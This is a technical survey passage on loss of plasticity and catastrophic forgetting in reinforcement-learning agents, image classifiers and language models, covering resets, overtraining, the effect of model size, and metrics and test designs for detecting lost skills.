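Weights tend to grow during long training, and this slows learning in the many networks that contain normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signal so that doubling all the weights before them leaves the output unchanged. *SingularClip* (2026) points out that doubling the weights also halves the gradient. A plain gradient step is then half as long and acts on weights twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate.

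This cause is hard to isolate because the suspected symptoms often appear together. In an agent studied in *AltNet* (2025), the weights grew, more units became inactive, and the features became less varied. A low average weight size can also mean that much of the network has stopped working. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) explains that weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, shrinks the weights of inactive units because no gradient opposes it.

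### Overfitting to early experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that excessive training on an agent's first experiences can reduce its ability to learn from later ones. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, the robot had still not recovered.

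An agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, which could explain its failure even if the network is undamaged. To test this, the researchers gave a new agent the replay buffer of a robot of the same design that had failed because it made nine updates per step instead of one. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and a network of that size could learn from them. This is the clearest evidence that an agent's current weights can prevent it from learning.

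Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, links this kind of damage to the agent's early targets, which lack structure and so encourage the network to memorise individual situations. One remedy is distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the trained agent's outputs.

### Resetting all or part of a network

Nikishin and colleagues periodically replaced some or all of an agent's layers with new random ones but kept the replay buffer. The agent lost much of its skill at each reset and usually regained it within a few thousand steps. On a set of simulated robot tasks, resets raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Resets made little difference on tasks the agent already learned well.

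Resetting a network deliberately makes it forget, and it then relearns from stored experience. When the researchers also emptied the buffer that held this experience, performance suffered badly. Full resets are therefore unsuitable for most language models, which would have to repeat an enormous amount of training. In *FIRE* (2026), a language model restarted from random weights did not outperform one that continued training, even though the second had already lost some ability to learn. A milder reinitialisation worked better than either.

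Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues presented continual backpropagation, which resets only a few units at a time, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) says the method tracks each unit's activity and regularly reinitialises those with low average activity. ReDo works similarly but selects units by a different rule. The *Nature* paper also helped to show that the problem extends beyond reinforcement learning. In its experiments with handwritten digits, networks lost the ability to learn after long training on changing data, and smaller networks lost it sooner.

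### Long training of language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table of word vectors. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

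The two smallest models learned Vietnamese less well after every additional cycle. Larger models at first improved, by more than 1.5% in the largest, before they too began to decline. The decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. By this formula, a model ten times as large lasts about seven times as long, and a model with a billion parameters starts to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. That prediction goes well beyond the sizes tested, but it roughly agrees with work by Springer and others, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training.

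Changing targets may not fully explain the decline, because models with 5 million to 27 million parameters also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial result after 475 billion tokens on the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the data changed, so changes in the data may speed up the decline without being necessary for it. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found a smaller loss of the ability to learn when the data changed gradually rather than abruptly.

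None of the usual symptoms tracked the decline consistently. In a 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew while the model was still getting better at learning. In a 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for 12 cycles while the model was getting worse at it. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became inactive, but a 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning without any further rise in inactive units.

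*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the loss of plasticity to a deeper cause, a collapse in the curvature of the loss function that leaves training few directions in which to make progress. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) notes that resetting units can work well without explaining why networks lose plasticity.

### Reward training of language models

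Training a language model with rewards can help it learn a new task faster. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical 600-million-parameter models on a simple game. In each pair, one model's rewards depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. When both learned a new game, the first improved by 4 percentage points more on average. Models that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those whose rewards didn't depend on their answers, so such rewards did little harm, at least over 64 updates.

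Longer training on one task can make a network less able to learn another. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards, then on writing search queries to check factual claims. Its accuracy on the second task fell almost to zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. The same model without the mathematics training learned the task.

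The stall looks like severe capacity loss, but a network that could still learn might also stall if all its answers were wrong, because it would get no training signal. Training the stalled model on correct answers written by someone else would distinguish the two explanations.

Another of their experiments suggests that the starting behaviour matters. A model learned to check claims, then to predict the output of computer programs, then to answer physics questions, with 200 steps on each. These are the accuracies on the programming task at the end of training:

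| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | 20.4% |
| With replay of earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| With a new prompt written at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| With prompts rewritten throughout training | 40.6% |

All five versions remembered the first task about equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. A better prompt raises accuracy by itself and also helps the model find answers that earn rewards. It does this without changing any weights, so much of the stall probably came from the model's poor first attempts. The stall also did not occur in a sequence of six easier tasks, where a 4-billion-parameter model learned each task within 100 steps of ordinary reward training.

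Too much supervised fine-tuning can also limit what a model gains from rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then applied the same reward training:

| Starting point | Average score before rewards | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
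| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The overtrained model started with a higher score but gained less. Its weights had moved much further from the original model's, and it put nearly all its probability on a single next token. It therefore sampled fewer alternatives, which could explain part of the smaller gain even if the network could still fit new targets.

To repair the trained model, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with the original model's, then reset the units that contributed most to its overconfidence to their original values. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so resetting units added little. For a larger model trained to use software tools, the original gap was much smaller, at 53.8 against 52.5.

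Training can sometimes recover from a plateau without any repair to the network. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a language model's performance sometimes stalled or suddenly dropped during long reinforcement learning runs. The researchers kept the model's weights, but updated the reference policy for the KL penalty and cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The model then continued to improve.

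In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in simulated robots. When an agent stopped improving, they loaded its checkpoint and set a tighter limit on how much the policy could change in each round of training. The agent began learning again immediately and reached the same level as one trained with that limit from the start. Before the change, large updates based on noisy data had kept pushing the policy past better solutions. Collecting more data before each update also prevented the plateau. With over a million simulations running in parallel, an agent in a varied physics game kept improving for a trillion steps.

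## Whether a larger network forgets less

A larger network has more room for skills and should have less overlap between them, by the 1/d argument that *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also uses to estimate a model's chance of forgetting a fact. An experiment with coding agents seems to confirm that size protects against forgetting. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to fix bugs in real software projects. The 4B model lost part of what it had mastered, and the 9B model did not.

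### Coding tasks retired from training

Both models started with the same 7,500 tasks and made eight attempts at each task that came up. When all eight succeeded, the training program retired the task permanently. By step 350 it had retired 44% of the tasks for the 4B model and 41% for the 9B.

On a separate test, SWE-bench Verified, the 4B model reached 64.2% at step 250 and then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. The average training reward barely fell, because it counted every retired task as solved:

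adjusted reward = (m + (D − m) r) / D

Here D is the number of tasks, m is the number retired, and r is the average reward on the rest. At step 450, 48% of the tasks were retired and r was about 0.26, which gave an adjusted reward of 0.61. Of that, 0.48 came from tasks that the program no longer checked.

For each model, Liu and colleagues sampled 900 tasks that it had retired by step 350, 300 from each of three collections. They tested the model on these tasks at steps 350 and 500, with four attempts per task. A correct fix scored 1, a failed attempt 0, and a malformed or cut-off output −1.

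| Model and collection | Average reward, step 350 → 500 | Solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, R2E-Gym | 0.952 → 0.851 | 87% → 69% |
| 4B, SWE-rebench | 0.946 → 0.845 | 87% → 70% |
| 4B, Scale-SWE | 0.968 → 0.852 | 92% → 75% |
| 9B, R2E-Gym | 0.973 → 0.968 | 91% → 92% |
| 9B, SWE-rebench | 0.963 → 0.951 | 89% → 88% |
| 9B, Scale-SWE | 0.970 → 0.967 | 92% → 92% |

Tasks retired by luck do not explain the 4B model's losses. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row, so the program could retire some tasks too early. But if it had retired many such tasks, the scores at step 350 would have been closer to 0.8 than to 0.95.

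The 9B model might also have retired easier tasks than the 4B. To rule this out, the researchers tested the 9B model from step 500 on the same 300 R2E-Gym tasks as the 4B. It scored 0.960, against 0.851 for the 4B at the same step.

The 4B model's average reward on the R2E-Gym tasks fell by 0.10, mostly because more of its valid attempts failed to fix the bug. Malformed or cut-off outputs explain a smaller part of the drop. They rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200 attempts. Even if all 25 extra ones replaced correct fixes, each lowering the reward by 2 points, the average would fall by only about 0.04.

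### Other differences between the two models

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the 4B model lacks the capacity to keep a growing set of mastered tasks while it learns the harder ones that remain. For this test, they trained both models with the same settings, and the retirement rule removed easy tasks from training at nearly the same rate for both. The rule alone therefore does not cause the forgetting.

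But the models differed in more than size. Before this training, the 9B model solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while the 4B model solved 47.4%. Whatever made the 9B model better at the start may also have made it forget less. The same learning rate can also disrupt one model more than another. Most comparisons in the paper rest on a single run.

The timing of the two tests also favours the 9B model. The 4B model peaked at step 250, so the tests span part of its decline, but the 9B model in this comparison did not peak until step 600 and might have started to forget later. A second 9B run, with more tasks and stricter limits on outdated training data, lost 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified in the 200 steps after its peak. This is much less than the 4B model lost, but it suggests that the larger model can also forget.

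The 4B model also seems unlikely to have simply run out of storage. At 2 bits per parameter, its 4 billion parameters hold about 8 billion bits, or roughly a million for each of the 7,500 tasks. Pre-training has already used an unknown share of that capacity, so the calculation does not rule out a shortage. Putting retired tasks back into the model's training would be a better test. If the model then kept them and still learned the new ones, that would show it had enough capacity all along. McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 arithmetic network showed the same thing when its problems were mixed in training.

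### Robot arms and image classifiers

Wołczyk and colleagues varied network size more systematically in RoboticSequence, where a simulated arm must learn two new tasks before it reaches two familiar ones. They tried nine networks, with two, three or four hidden layers of 256, 512 or 1,024 units. The smallest has about 66,000 connections between its hidden layers, and the largest has about 3.1 million.

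Experiments with a robot arm showed no clear relation between network size and forgetting. With two or four layers, plain fine-tuning gained little from the arm's old skills. With three layers it gained more, but success on the familiar jobs still dropped to zero before recovering fairly quickly. Behavioural cloning worked well at every size. Elastic weight consolidation tended to fail with two layers, perhaps because holding the weights of such a small network in place leaves it too little freedom to learn. In Atari games, doubling the network's capacity also helped much less than giving the Memento agent separate weights.

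Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger image classifiers forgot much less. They pre-trained networks on about 14 million images in 26,000 categories. Each network then learned to tell apart five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, and then five others, such as ships and dogs. The researchers tried several learning rates for the second task and recorded accuracy on both tasks throughout, so they could compare how much accuracy each network had lost on the first task when it reached a given accuracy on the second.

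A vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers) with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Among ResNets, an older design, larger networks also forgot less.

The benefit of size depended on pre-training. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets from random weights, the larger ones forgot about as much as the smaller ones. Pre-trained networks usually reach higher accuracy on the first task, which could make it unfair to compare them with randomly initialized ones. The researchers therefore stopped training the pre-trained networks on that task early, so that both kinds began the second task with equal accuracy on the first. The pre-trained networks still forgot less.

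The networks' internal features suggest a reason. The average overlap between the features of object classes from different tasks, where 0 means perpendicular, was 0.91 in a ResNet trained from random weights and 0.47 in a pre-trained one of the same size. The overlap shrank with size in pre-trained networks but showed no clear trend in networks trained from random weights. Extra dimensions reduce interference only if the network uses them to separate its skills, and broad pre-training seems to encourage this.

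The robot results are therefore compatible with the image results. Before fine-tuning, the arm's policy had learned only two jobs, which offer far less variety than 14 million images. It also trained for far longer than the classifiers, which took only 500 steps on each task. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width strongly protects against forgetting, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that longer training can eliminate the benefit of size. It adds that the effect of size depends on feature learning, or how much a network changes its internal features as it trains.

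Even the large pre-trained classifiers lost some of their original accuracy. After training on a few kinds of object, the largest vision transformer kept 90% of its accuracy on the 26,000 categories, and the smallest kept 68%. After training on photographs of house numbers, the largest kept 63% and the smallest kept 3%. Larger ResNets also forgot less than smaller ones, but the largest, with 62.6 million parameters, kept only 47% of its accuracy after the objects and less than 1% after the house numbers. A vision transformer one-eleventh its size kept more, so a network's design and training settings can outweigh its number of parameters.

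### Language models that lost more as they grew

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite trend, which *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists among earlier findings on forgetting. They took four sizes of BLOOMZ, a language model trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned each on five writing tasks in turn. The tasks included simplifying text, explaining why two sentences are unrelated and writing headlines. The researchers measured forgetting as the percentage by which each test score fell from its starting value, averaged over the five stages of training:

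| Parameters | General knowledge (MMLU), before → after | Forgetting | Reading comprehension, before → after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 26.8% |

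MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest model began 2 points above that level and the largest 8 points above it, and both ended close to it. The smallest model could therefore hardly have lost more. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' higher starting scores explain the trend.

Reading comprehension is more informative because the final scores differ. The largest model lost more points than the smallest but still finished with a higher score. On a group of reasoning tests, the largest model finished at 49.2%, above the smallest model's starting score of 47.4%. A developer who needs the best final model would therefore choose the largest one, even though it forgot more by this measure.

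The experiment also used the same learning rate at every size. Unlike Ramasesh and colleagues, Luo and colleagues did not compare networks at equal accuracy on the new task, so some of the BLOOMZ models may have changed more than the task required. Ramasesh and colleagues mostly measured the loss of a small task learned just before, while Luo and colleagues measured the loss of general abilities from pre-training. In a preliminary test, Ramasesh and colleagues also fine-tuned language models of up to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and the larger ones achieved better combined performance on the two. Together, the two studies do not show that size protects image networks and harms language models.

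*CapTrack* (2026) grouped language models from several families by size and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most capabilities. Smaller models clearly lost more only in how they cited sources. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still forgot catastrophically under some training settings. Other settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, so limited capacity alone cannot explain the loss.

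### How longer pre-training can make a model easier to damage

Longer pre-training usually makes a language model better, but it can also make the model lose more during fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters. After instruction training, checkpoints from beyond 2.5 trillion tokens did worse than earlier ones, both at following instructions and on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. The checkpoints were all the same size, so size cannot explain the difference.

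OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may resist overtraining, or this model's pre-training may simply have been too short to cause a decline. The 1B model had seen 2,500 tokens per parameter when the decline appeared, while the 7B model had seen about 430 by the end of the test. If the threshold depends on this ratio, the 7B model would reach it at 17.5 trillion tokens.

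A shortage of capacity is one possible explanation for forgetting, because a model that has fitted its pre-training data more closely has more to lose when it learns something else. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that capacity is not the only cause. They fine-tuned four models of a billion parameters each at several learning rates and compared them when they fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had moved further from those of the original model. Capacity was the same at every rate, so the difference must have come from the size of the training steps.

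Their explanation rests on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves as the weights change. In a simple case, the loss is a parabola with sharpness S and a current slope of 1. One step with learning rate η moves the weight by η and lowers the loss by η(1 − ηS/2). The movement for each unit of progress is therefore

1 / (1 − ηS/2)

With η = 0.1 and S = 4, this is 1.25. If S rises to 10, it becomes 2, so the weight moves twice as far as the loss falls. Lowering η to 0.02 brings it back to 1.11. A sharper model changes more while learning the same amount, and a lower learning rate reduces the extra change. Rofin and colleagues measured the same pattern in OLMo-1B, where each larger step increased feature drift more than it improved the fit.

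Sharpness can rise during pre-training because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. At a constant learning rate η, a network's sharpness tends to grow to about 2/η, where the formula above breaks down and steps stop making progress. Lowering η from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this limit from 200 to 2,000. Researchers have not proved that large language models follow this rule exactly, but the measurements fit it. Rofin and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of five language models and measured how much the outputs changed. Two of the models had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pre-training, and their sensitivity stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased sharply at the same point.

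By this account, the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens by itself, causes overtraining. The evidence is mostly correlational and mainly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues also compared models by how well they fitted the fine-tuning examples, not by how well they performed on new ones, so the results do not show how low a learning rate is best in practice.

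Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pre-training reduced forgetting in every image network they tested, even though the learning rate fell during pre-training. They compared the networks using each one's best trade-off across several fine-tuning learning rates, which would hide damage that appears only at high rates. They also measured how well a network kept a newly learned task, whereas overtraining damages abilities learned in pre-training.

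### More parameters, better pre-training or more varied data

Varied training data can reduce forgetting without any change in the network's size. Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B with extra training on 52,000 varied instructions. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the five writing tasks. LLaMA's reading comprehension score fell from 41.4% to 27.6%, while Alpaca's fell only from 44.5% to 37.6%. LLaMA had to learn to follow instructions at the same time as the new tasks, which may account for part of the difference. In another run, they mixed 10,000 varied instructions into LLaMA's training on the writing tasks. Its score on humanities questions then fell from 34.7% to about 30%, compared with 26.8% without the added instructions.

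The content of the new data can matter much more than the number of parameters. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained two models from the Pythia family on 40 million tokens of mathematics, code or Korean. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on other kinds of text:

| New data | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.043 | 0.056 |
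| Code | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Korean | 0.657 | 0.512 |

The larger model forgot slightly more than the smaller one after training on mathematics and code, and less after training on Korean. The smaller model forgot about fifteen times as much after Korean as after mathematics, and the larger model about nine times as much. The results for different training data are not exactly comparable, because the tests left out whichever kind of text the model had just learned.

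Han and colleagues traced much of the forgetting to words that the new data rarely contain. Every training step slightly lowers the score of each token that is not the right answer, so training on Korean text repeatedly lowers the scores of English tokens that never appear in it and never raises them. The optimiser Adam makes this worse because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small constant ε. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, a token's weights move at 91% of full speed at the default ε of 10⁻⁸, but at only 0.1% when ε is 10⁻⁴. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and did not harm learning of the new data. In the eighth setting, the smallest model had collapsed at its usual learning rate. More varied data would reduce the same problem by occasionally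 raising the scores of the old words.

For a small policy trained on a few jobs, such as the robot arm, adding parameters doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, and protecting or replaying the old situations works better. For image classifiers, broad pre-training reduces forgetting, and adding parameters after that reduces it further. Fine-tuned language models benefit most clearly from varied data and a low learning rate. Larger ones often score higher after fine-tuning, mainly because they scored higher before it. For models with very long pre-training, better pre-training means avoiding excessive sharpness, and training on more tokens can make forgetting worse.

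The coding agent experiment cannot separate the effect of the 9B model's larger size from that of its better starting policy. Both models trained on the same tasks, so more varied data does not explain the 9B's advantage over the 4B, but returning some retired tasks to training might still have protected the 4B from forgetting.

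## Detecting lost skills between checkpoints and during use

Liu and colleagues found the 4B coding model's lost skills by retesting it on tasks that the training program had retired. Any developer who keeps old tasks and earlier checkpoints can run such a test. During use, there is usually no correct answer to compare with, so a warning has to come from the input or the policy's output.

### A score for every task after every stage

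The basic record of forgetting is a table with a row for each training stage and a column for each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write R_i,j for the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Suppose a game agent trains on three rooms in turn, and someone tests it in all three after each stage:

| After training on | Skull room | Ladder room | Door room |
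|---|---|---|---|
| Skull room | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Ladder room | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| Door room | 60% | 85% | 80% |

The final average is 75%. Backward transfer measures how much later training changed the earlier skills. With T tasks, it is

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i)

where the sum runs over every task except the last. Success in the skull room fell by 30 points after the agent finished training there, and success in the ladder room rose by 20, so backward transfer is (−30 + 20)/2 = −5 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "catastrophic forgetting" for a large negative value. Here the value is small, although the agent has lost a third of its success in the skull room.

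The same table also shows forward transfer, which is how earlier training affects scores on later tasks. To calculate it, subtract an untrained network's score on each later task from the trained network's score just before it trains on that task, then average the differences. If the untrained network never succeeds, forward transfer here is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 points.

In one of their experiments, a small network learned to read digits in 20 stages, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through each stage's data, it ended with an average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes per stage, the figures were 43% and −40 points. These results imply that the extra passes raised accuracy just after each stage from about 61% to 81%, but that the network then lost far more of it. The final average alone would suggest that the extra passes had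 made the network learn less well.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also check for harm before each update. Their method stores examples of earlier tasks and computes the inner product between the new gradient and the gradient for each earlier task. If any product is negative, the method changes the update as little as possible so that none are. With one pass per stage, this raised average accuracy to 86% and backward transfer to +5 points.

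*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tests agents far more often than once per stage. The agents learn a sequence of tasks built on the video game *Doom*, such as shooting enemies, hiding from them and collecting health kits. Each task lasts 200,000 steps, and after every 1,000 the agent plays ten episodes of every task in the sequence, or 128,000 test episodes in total for eight tasks. Scores run from 0 for an agent acting at random to 1 for an agent trained on that task alone until it stopped improving.

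A forgetting score means little without a measure of how much the agent learned. Averaged over five sequences, plain fine-tuning's success on a task fell by 0.53 between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. With PackNet, which reserves some of the network's weights for each task, it fell by 0.01. But on the hardest sequence, plain fine-tuning lost only 0.10, because its average success was 0.02 and it had almost nothing to forget. Elastic weight consolidation lost nothing on average, but its agents learned new tasks much more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

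Backward transfer compares only two points in time, so it also misses the decline of a skill that improves during later training and then falls back. Unrecovered loss, which Shen and colleagues measure from the best checkpoint so far, detects this decline.

### Losses hidden inside one score

The score on a single test can hide losses in the same way. If a model learns to answer 150 of 1,000 questions but now misses 120 that it used to get right, its score rises by 3 percentage points. The gains don't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

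In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compare answers one question at a time. They count an answer as forgotten if it was right before a training stage and wrong after it. They call the opposite change, from wrong to right, "backward transfer", so in their work the term covers only gains.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. The researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. With four options, a guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so the number of lucky answers is a third of the number of wrong ones. If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it, the share of questions that guessing alone should turn from right to wrong is

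(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Say accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model loses 10% of the answers and gains none. Before training, 20% of its answers were wrong, so about 6.7% were lucky. Multiplying by the 30% that are wrong afterwards gives 2%, which leaves 8% as real forgetting. (The paper's text says about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.)

The correction is probably too small. It assumes that the questions a model guesses before training are unrelated to those it guesses afterwards, but a model is likely to lack many of the same facts both times. For example, a model that training has not changed might know 73.3% of the answers and guess the rest, scoring 80% both times. If it guesses afresh each time, 5% of the questions go from right to wrong by luck. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 3.7%.

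Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes this error smaller. Harmon and colleagues think INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, barely changed during its last round of training. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, which gives a rough idea of how much apparent forgetting comes from noise.

The same reasoning gives the most that a model can forget, which is the share of answers it really knew:

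(k·a − 1)/(k − 1)

At 80% accuracy with four options, this is 73%.

### Gains and losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and further training, using 12 public benchmarks that they divided into nearly 100 smaller tests. They call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. These are some of the totals from the 2025 version of the paper, corrected for guessing:

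| Original model | After further training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruct version | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct version | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Coder version | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math version | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 Distill | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMath2 | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Most of the losses are low or moderate, and they are easy to miss. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8% of the answers during instruction training, yet the share of questions it could answer without guessing rose from 69.7% to 71.3%. The high losses mostly came from training on a narrow range of material, as with OpenMath2.

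Instruction training caused the Llama model to lose the largest share of answers in the culture group (25.3%) and the general knowledge group (20.6%). It lost only 5.9% in science and technology, and in mathematics it gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%. The culture group contains just two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes a test of counting objects, so the results don't show that models forget cultural facts in general.

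Some answers counted as lost were present in a form that the grading program missed. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, and others gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. When Harmon and colleagues gave coding models the same prompts as chat models, forgetting looked large, but it was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples. The later version of the paper also uses a language model as a grader to reduce this problem.

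Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they do not separate the two in their results. For example, the two 32-billion-parameter models in the table have nearly the same gains and losses, although QwQ relied on reinforcement learning and R1 Distill on supervised answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues, like Shenfeld and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Their experiments are better evidence about the method itself because they hold the task fixed, whereas released models also differ in training data and training length, and have often gone through both kinds of training.

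A model can keep its knowledge and still behave differently after further training. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built *CapTrack* to measure such changes and tested models with up to 80 billion parameters. They found pronounced changes in knowledge, robustness and default behaviour. Instruction fine-tuning caused the largest changes. Training on people's preferences between answers caused smaller ones and sometimes restored part of what a model had lost.

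Laboratories sometimes report such losses themselves. According to Harmon and colleagues, DeepSeek reported in 2024 that instruction training had made its models, including one with 67 billion parameters, worse at completing sentences. A user who switched from the original model to the instruction-trained one could therefore get worse sentence completions, even though the newer version was better at following requests.

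### Designing a test for lost skills

A test that always starts at the beginning of a game measures late skills poorly. If an agent reaches the skull room in 2% of its games, 1,000 full games produce only about 20 attempts at the skull. The total score also changes when the agent reaches the room more or less often, even if its skill there stays the same. Starting all 1,000 games in the room gives 1,000 attempts, and the score no longer depends on how often the agent gets there. Wołczyk and colleagues used this method with their saved NetHack games and with Room 7 of *Montezuma's Revenge*. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to load a half-finished repair and let the agent continue.

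The saved positions need to be varied, and an expert or an earlier checkpoint should be able to succeed from each of them. Some positions in the Memento experiment did not meet the second requirement. Rare situations also need their own score, because they barely affect an average over the training mixture.

Retired tasks should stay in the test set, because the training reward no longer covers them. If the program puts failed tasks back into training, the developer also needs a separate group of retired tasks used only for testing. Otherwise the scores come from tasks that the program retrains whenever the policy fails them, and they don't measure performance on retired tasks that get no further training.

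Small tests produce false alarms. If p and q are the success rates at two checkpoints, with n independent attempts at each, the standard error of the difference is

√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n)

If a skill's success rate drops from 90% to 80%, the standard error of the measured drop is 16 percentage points with 10 attempts per checkpoint, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400. Ten attempts therefore can't reliably detect the drop, and a hundred barely can. Tomilin and colleagues use only ten episodes per test, but they average over several tests and repeat each experiment ten times. Testing many skills also produces false alarms, since among 100 unchanged skills, two or three will appear to have dropped by more than two standard errors.

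Identifying which tasks a policy has lost takes even more care, because a task can look lost by chance. Suppose a policy solves a task 80% of the time, and a developer counts the task as mastered when four attempts out of four succeed. The policy passes this test 41% of the time. Even if its skill doesn't change, it has a 24% chance of passing at one checkpoint and failing at the next.

The simplest control is to run the old checkpoint twice. If it fails 40 of the tasks it solved the first time, roughly 80 of the 120 losses in the earlier example remain to be explained. Tasks chosen because the old checkpoint solved them will include some lucky successes, so its second run is a fairer baseline than its first.

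### Output uncertainty, ensembles and random networks

Tests cover only the situations someone thought to save. A robot or game agent meets many others in use, and three kinds of signal can warn that a situation is unfamiliar to it.

The cheapest is the policy's own uncertainty. The network gives each action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z)

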